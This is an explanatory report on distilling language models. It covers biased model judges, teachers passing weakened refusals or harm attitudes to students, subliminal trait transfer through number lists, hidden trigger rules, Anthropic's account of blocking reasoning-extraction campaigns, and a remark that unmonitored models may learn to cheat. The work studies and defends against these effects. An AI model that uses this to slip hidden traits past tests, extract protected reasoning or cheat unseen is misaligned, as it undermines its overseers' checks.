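All five averages fell, and the smallest model lost by far the most. R1, the teacher of four of the models, beat DeepSeek's comparable non-reasoning model on both tests, so the students did not simply inherit the decline. Yao and colleagues observed that students often repeated the same flawed idea in different words, and that their confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether they were right. Training without imitation can also cause a decline. A 7-billion-parameter Xiaomi model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

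### How the judging misled

When Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge in 2023, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so they would not have revealed the problem either. One reason to distrust such ratings is that model judges have tended to favor long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared a GPT-4 model's ordinary answers with those it gave when asked to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons against the ordinary ones, and the detailed answers won 64.3%.

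Dubois and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a statistical model to the judge's choices. In simplified notation, it gives the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's as

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(a + \phi\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + d_x\right)$$

where $a$ is the tested model's general advantage, $\Delta\ell$ is how much longer its answer is, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, $\phi$ is the judge's sensitivity to length and $d_x$ is an adjustment for the instruction. To get the corrected score, they set $\Delta\ell$ to zero. Suppose $a$ is −0.5, $\phi$ is 1, $d_x$ is 0 and the answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, and the model wins $\sigma(0.26)$, or 56% of the time. Without the length term it wins $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%, so a model that seemed better than the baseline is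 in fact worse.

With the correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 scored 41.9% and 51.6%. Alpaca, whose answers were short, rose from 2.6% to 5.9%. The benchmark's rank correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The method doesn't correct for other influences, such as tone and layout. It also doesn't assume that a judge prefers long or short answers, which is useful because judges now differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that a Llama judge and two others preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral.

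Judges also favor models trained on their own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained separate students on each set of answers, and then used the same three models as judges. For each pair of judges, they measured by what percentage a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates for that student. For Qwen students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess was 28%, which would result if a student won 64% of comparisons under its own teacher and 36% under the other. There was hardly any bias between GPT-4o and Llama. The bias was strongest for the smallest students, perhaps because they learn little beyond format and wording. Zephyr may have benefited from a similar bias, since it trained on GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 then graded it on MT-Bench.

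### Which safety habits carry over

Refusing is partly a matter of style, so one might expect imitators to learn it easily. Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies became less toxic with more imitation data, because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did. But when a teacher runs as a hosted service, some of its safety may come from outside the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of DeepSeek's internal safety questions, and to 8.5% when an external filter reviewed risky conversations. Someone who downloads R1 to use as a teacher gets it without the filter.

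Reasoning students inherit a mix of good and bad behaviors. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared one with an ordinary chat model. The student leaked private information less often, but it gave stereotyped answers to neutral prompts 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the chat model. It refused many harmless questions about ethics but declined only 8% of questions about events after its training data ended. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, in several model families, later tuning on harmless tasks can also weaken a student's existing refusals.

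A distilled model's trustworthiness can change with little effect on its ordinary performance. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) adjusted small GPT-2 students after distillation and raised their scores on a measure of ethical judgment by 5 to 9%. The students' ability to predict text changed by less than 2%.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, showed that a student model can pick up its teacher's attitude to harm from answers that have nothing to do with safety. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B to serve as teachers, one more willing to accept a risk of harm to people and one less willing. Both answered the same science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both got right. They trained students from three model families on one teacher's answers or the other's, then tested the students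 on business decisions in which reaching a goal would put people at risk.

| Student | Avoided harm after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher | After learning from the harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.1, 8 billion | 51.5% | 28.1% |

The teachers differed by 31 points, so most of the difference carried over to these students. Two standard refusal tests showed no consistent difference between the students, so a builder who relied on those tests would have missed the one that carried over.

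The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions, usually ordinary words such as "how". Leaving those positions out of the loss narrowed the gap by 8 points for Qwen and 14 for Granite. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the gap. Preference training for safety made students of the harm-accepting teacher more cautious, but still less cautious than students of the unmodified teacher given the same training. On-policy distillation also passed on the attitude, with gaps of 7 and 9 points, even though the students wrote all the text. The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the main experiment with Mistral teachers. They also made their teachers differ on purpose, so two ordinary commercial models may differ less.

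Teachers with weakened refusals can also pass on that weakness. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), students trained on such teachers' answers to harmless questions. When the teacher's refusals were severely weakened, Llama 2 students inherited 25 to 32% of the weakening and a Qwen2.5 student up to 61%. Rare habits seem to transfer less well. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's text picked up little of a hidden rule to refuse whenever a trigger appeared, while students trained on the teacher's token probabilities could pick up much more.

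### Subliminal learning

A student can even pick up a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* the following year. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experiment. The teacher has a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and it continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards anything that isn't a number. A student trained on the remaining numbers, without the system prompt, becomes more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

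Cloud and colleagues found this *subliminal learning* when teacher and student shared a base model or had closely matched ones, but mostly not when the models were unrelated. The numbers presumably contain slight statistical traces of the teacher's internal state, and a student with nearly the same weights can fit them most easily by moving toward that state. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a related mechanism in its title, in which the system prompt acts like a fixed direction added to the teacher's internal activity and the student learns that direction.

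Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, and with LoRA it was strongest at middle ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect can still occur in models made by small builders, since many of them use LoRA and keep the default prompt.

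In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a liking for owls down a chain of ten Qwen students. Each student was a fresh copy of the same model, trained on numbers from the model before it. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still leaned in the teacher's direction. The team chose two of its three starting teachers because they produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rates may not be typical.

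According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students can also take on traits related to the teacher's. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge passed on a preference through its scores alone, but the researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on another model.

### Testing a copy

Before calling a student model aligned, a builder should compare it with both its teacher and the model it started from. If possible, they should also train a second student on another teacher's answers to the same questions, because only comparing the two students shows what came from the original teacher. This matters most when teacher and student belong to the same model family, a pairing that otherwise works well for on-policy distillation.

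Evaluators should score factual questions against an answer key and count wrong answers separately from "I don't know" responses. Some questions should cover events after the model's training data ended. For open-ended questions, the judge model should come from a different family than the teacher and compare each pair of answers in both orders, and evaluators should measure its preference for length. An expert should read at least some answers in any field where users will rely on them.

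Safety tests should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and decisions in which a goal conflicts with someone's welfare. The builder should run them with and without the system prompt used in training, and without any filter that the finished service will add. A hundred prompts are too few to detect small differences. When 6 of 100 answers from one of König and colleagues' student models were unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate ran from 2.8% to 12.5%. The builder should rerun the safety tests after every later round of tuning, even if the tuning material is harmless.

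## Developers' reports on copying and open replication

Researchers who published their methods built most of the imitation models in these tests. In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of secretly copying its Claude models on a much larger scale. Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because it competes with the companies, and outsiders can't see the traffic its reports describe.

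### What Anthropic reported

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three developers.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
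| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

DeepSeek's share is small by the standards of the field. The company trained its own student models on 800,000 of R1's answers, more than five times the number in its share. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges represent far fewer completed tasks, because an agent sends many requests to complete one task. Lambert cites figures from Microsoft in which a software engineering task takes 249 turns. At that length, MiniMax's exchanges would make about 52,000 complete trajectories, roughly half as many as Raoof and colleagues used to train one of their agents.

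Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with "high confidence" from technical records of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The post describes this evidence but doesn't publish it, so readers cannot verify the attribution from it.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, the figure for Alibaba was over 151 million between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so either the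 traffic grew very fast over the summer or Anthropic had since linked more of it to Alibaba.

The September figure appeared alongside accusations against seven China-based labs. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) names Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Xiaomi among them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source of these stories, says only one distillation case involved the company's most capable class of models.

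Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of feeding their own users' conversations into Claude and training on its replies. Some conversations contained sensitive information about individuals and multinational companies. If this is true, those users have at least as much reason to complain as Anthropic does. A lab would want such data because the questions are real and, as in DAgger, the teacher responds to situations the student has actually reached.

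### Replies and outside views

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked Alibaba for comment in June but had received no answer when it published. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He attributed the accusations to "technological hegemony anxiety", called them an attempt to "kick away the ladder", and said that distillation is common throughout the industry.

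Anthropic agrees with him on that last point. Its February post calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that leading labs routinely distill their own models, so the dispute is about permission. Tian, who does not speak for any of the accused labs, may be right about Anthropic's motives, but those motives have no bearing on whether the exchanges took place. In September the Chinese government responded by threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

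Some American observers accept that Chinese companies distill American models but doubt how much it matters. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, found strong evidence of this distillation but called it "far from the only factor". Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models. Anthropic claims that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and uses this claim to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

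The number of exchanges doesn't show how much Claude's answers improved the accused labs' models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those answers, which only the accused labs could do for their own models. Published experiments show that training on a teacher model's reasoning can greatly improve a small student model, but DeepSeek built R1, the teacher in many of these experiments, largely with reinforcement learning.

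Anthropic also argues that illicit copies are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Outside tests only partly support this, since a model trained on another model's answers can learn to refuse requests but doesn't get that model's external filters.

### Full reasoning against summaries

In October Anthropic reported a distillation test of its own. The results, as 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, concern models trained on the output of Claude Opus 4.8:

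| Training material | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Complete reasoning | 80.4% |
| Summarized reasoning | 71.8% |

The benchmark has 500 problems, so the gap is 43 problems, more than chance variation in the test would normally produce. Chance variation in training is harder to rule out with only one pair of scores. The scores also don't measure how much either student model learned, since that depends on what it could do before training.

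Anthropic has a commercial reason to call its hidden reasoning valuable, but the result fits the OpenThoughts experiment, in which cutting the teacher's rechecking roughly halved the student's score. OpenAI found a similar difference in coding and defensive security. After instruction tuning and a little reinforcement learning, students given exact reasoning beat those given high-level summaries, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

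Still, 71.8% is a high score. Hiding the full reasoning makes a copied model worse but doesn't prevent copying, and a lab that wants a cheap coding model might settle for the summaries.

### The claimed fall in copying

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says "early evidence" suggests that distillers collect around 90 to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more precise statement from the company, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

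According to 许, Anthropic restricts access to reasoning that Claude has already produced, runs a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract it, and makes repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts. On OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei.

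Both companies are evaluating their own defenses. Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so an undetected campaign would make the fall look larger than it was. OpenAI's test covers only the methods its staff thought of.

A large fall in data may also cause a much smaller fall in what a student model learns. A lab that lost 99% of 151 million usable examples would still have 1.5 million, more than the entire OpenThoughts set. This comparison somewhat overstates what the lab would have left, since many of those exchanges would be fragments of longer tasks. In the controlled experiments, returns often flattened well before a million examples, especially on problems the student could nearly solve already.

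Anthropic says it has turned away "meaningful" revenue, on trillions of tokens, and that the industry's incentives favor doing nothing because distillers are paying customers. This is one of the more believable parts of its account because companies rarely boast of losing sales, although the loss does support Anthropic's request that other developers adopt similar defenses.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents protecting reasoning as a safety measure. O'Shei objects that it also creates a safety risk. Customers pay for reasoning tokens and use them to follow what an agent is doing, and the reasoning is often the first sign that something has gone wrong. A customer who can't read it may not discover a mistake until the agent has deleted something.

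### What this means for lawful builders

The same contracts apply to a builder with a few hundred dollars as to a lab running a campaign of millions of exchanges. Anthropic says that the three labs in its February post violated its terms of service. OpenAI's terms already banned developing competitors when Alpaca was released. Whether a small assistant for a veterinary clinic counts as a competitor depends on the wording of the terms, so a builder who is unsure should ask the provider.

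Even with permission, a builder may trigger the defenses. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive requests that target a narrow ability, a pattern that also fits Self-Instruct or any other pipeline that generates training data. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. At that rate, a job of 50,000 requests could still have up to 50 wrongly blocked, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since late September.

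Hidden reasoning also makes closed models less useful as teachers. A builder who pays for answers may get only a summary of the reasoning, or just the final answer. This may be why GPT-5.3-Codex did badly as a teacher in OpenThoughts-Agent. On-policy distillation from closed models is usually not possible either.

The obvious alternative is an open-weight teacher whose license permits training on its output. Developers can see such a model's full reasoning and exact probabilities, and its provider can't withdraw it. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license and explicitly allows people to distill it. Some licenses for downloadable models, however, restrict what people may do with the models' answers.

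Anthropic's accusations complicate this choice, because several of the best open teachers come from companies it has named. Raoof and colleagues picked GLM 4.7 from Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did about as well. If such a model had learned from Claude without permission, its developer's license could not resolve Anthropic's complaint. The campaigns Anthropic describes can't have influenced older releases such as Qwen2.5, which came out in 2024. A cautious builder can also choose a teacher with public training data, but there are far fewer of these.

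### Marin's Snowball

Open projects face the different problem of doing the whole job without a large company's resources. Marin, an open development project funded by a nonprofit, released Snowball in October 2026. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how the team built it. Snowball is a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token, and the team trained it on 10 trillion tokens.

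By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That would cost around $230,000 on rented H100s at the speed and price assumed earlier. The true cost is probably higher, since mixture-of-experts models tend to use chips less efficiently and Marin used Google's TPUs. Either way, the cost is more than 30 times the headline price of Puro-2B.

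Feuer compares the post-training to a hedge maze. The team trained over 100 versions of Snowball, and most got worse on at least some of the benchmarks. The released version descends from 14 models through 15 steps of instruction tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of preference training, and merging. A builder who sees only the final recipe would not know how many attempts it took.

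The team estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size and level with GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Snowball's average rank across the team's benchmarks was 8.13 and GPT-OSS's was 8.93, where lower is better. This difference is not statistically significant, since the team calculated that it would have to be at least 4.14. Marin chose the benchmarks and the comparison models, but it published its testing rules, and anyone can repeat the tests.

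Feuer attributes part of the difficulty to a shortage of public, high-quality data for reinforcement learning and to free software that is less mature than what leading labs use. Other young labs buy private datasets from brokers and hire engineers to write their own software. Instruction tuning needs only questions and answers, but reinforcement learning for agents needs tasks, a working environment to attempt them in and a reliable way to check the results. Such datasets are much harder to assemble than the competition problems that DeepScaleR used.

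Marin invites outsiders to contribute, so it has some interest in pointing out what is missing. Its complaint is plausible, though, because the team had the computing power for pretraining and still found post-training hard. The project has begun to address the shortage by publishing its data, code and failed experiments.

### Is complete post-training moving out of reach?

In his November 2026 talk, Lambert compares post-training now with pretraining in early 2023, when pretraining was becoming too expensive for most outsiders. His main evidence is the SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing rose from 5% to 55% in under three years.

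The amount of computing used for post-training must have risen greatly, along with its share. If the two companies' total computing grew tenfold over that period, post-training computing would have grown 110-fold while pretraining stayed at about the same level. The estimate comes from an outside research firm, and its later quarters are projections, so readers can have much confidence only in the direction and rough size of the change.

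Lambert also explains that leading labs spend computing on language models that grade answers no program can check, and on agents whose tasks last for hours. In the Microsoft figures for a million rollouts from one day, the median rollout took 2 minutes for instruction following, 7 for mathematics and science, and 93 for software engineering. An agent with ten hours on one GPU, as in PostTrainBench, could run only six 93-minute rollouts in sequence. If training had to wait for each batch to finish, that would allow at most about six updates. Renting more GPUs would allow larger batches but wouldn't make each one finish sooner.

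According to Lambert, OpenAI said that monitoring its models' reasoning takes about 20% as much computing as running the models. A small builder can skip monitoring, but is then less likely to notice that its model has learned to cheat.

Lambert calls the problem "solvable" with a lot of funding and commitment. He is executive director of Trillium Labs, which would presumably benefit if funders agreed with him. Snowball partly supports his argument, since a well-equipped open project ended up about a year behind, and it also suggests that the gap is not yet hopeless.

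Small training runs keep getting cheaper. A GPT-2-level base model now costs under $100 to train, and a simple tuning run costs a few dollars. The price of repeating an old result can keep falling while the cost of matching the newest models rises. Almost anyone can afford to build an assistant that would have impressed people in 2023, but not a competitive software agent.

Lambert also says the open literature on post-training has "a lot of empty space", including ideas he expects to matter in five or more years. Work on those ideas doesn't always need a frontier budget. For example, Hübotter and colleagues' science and tool-use runs would cost about $66 each at October's H100 price.
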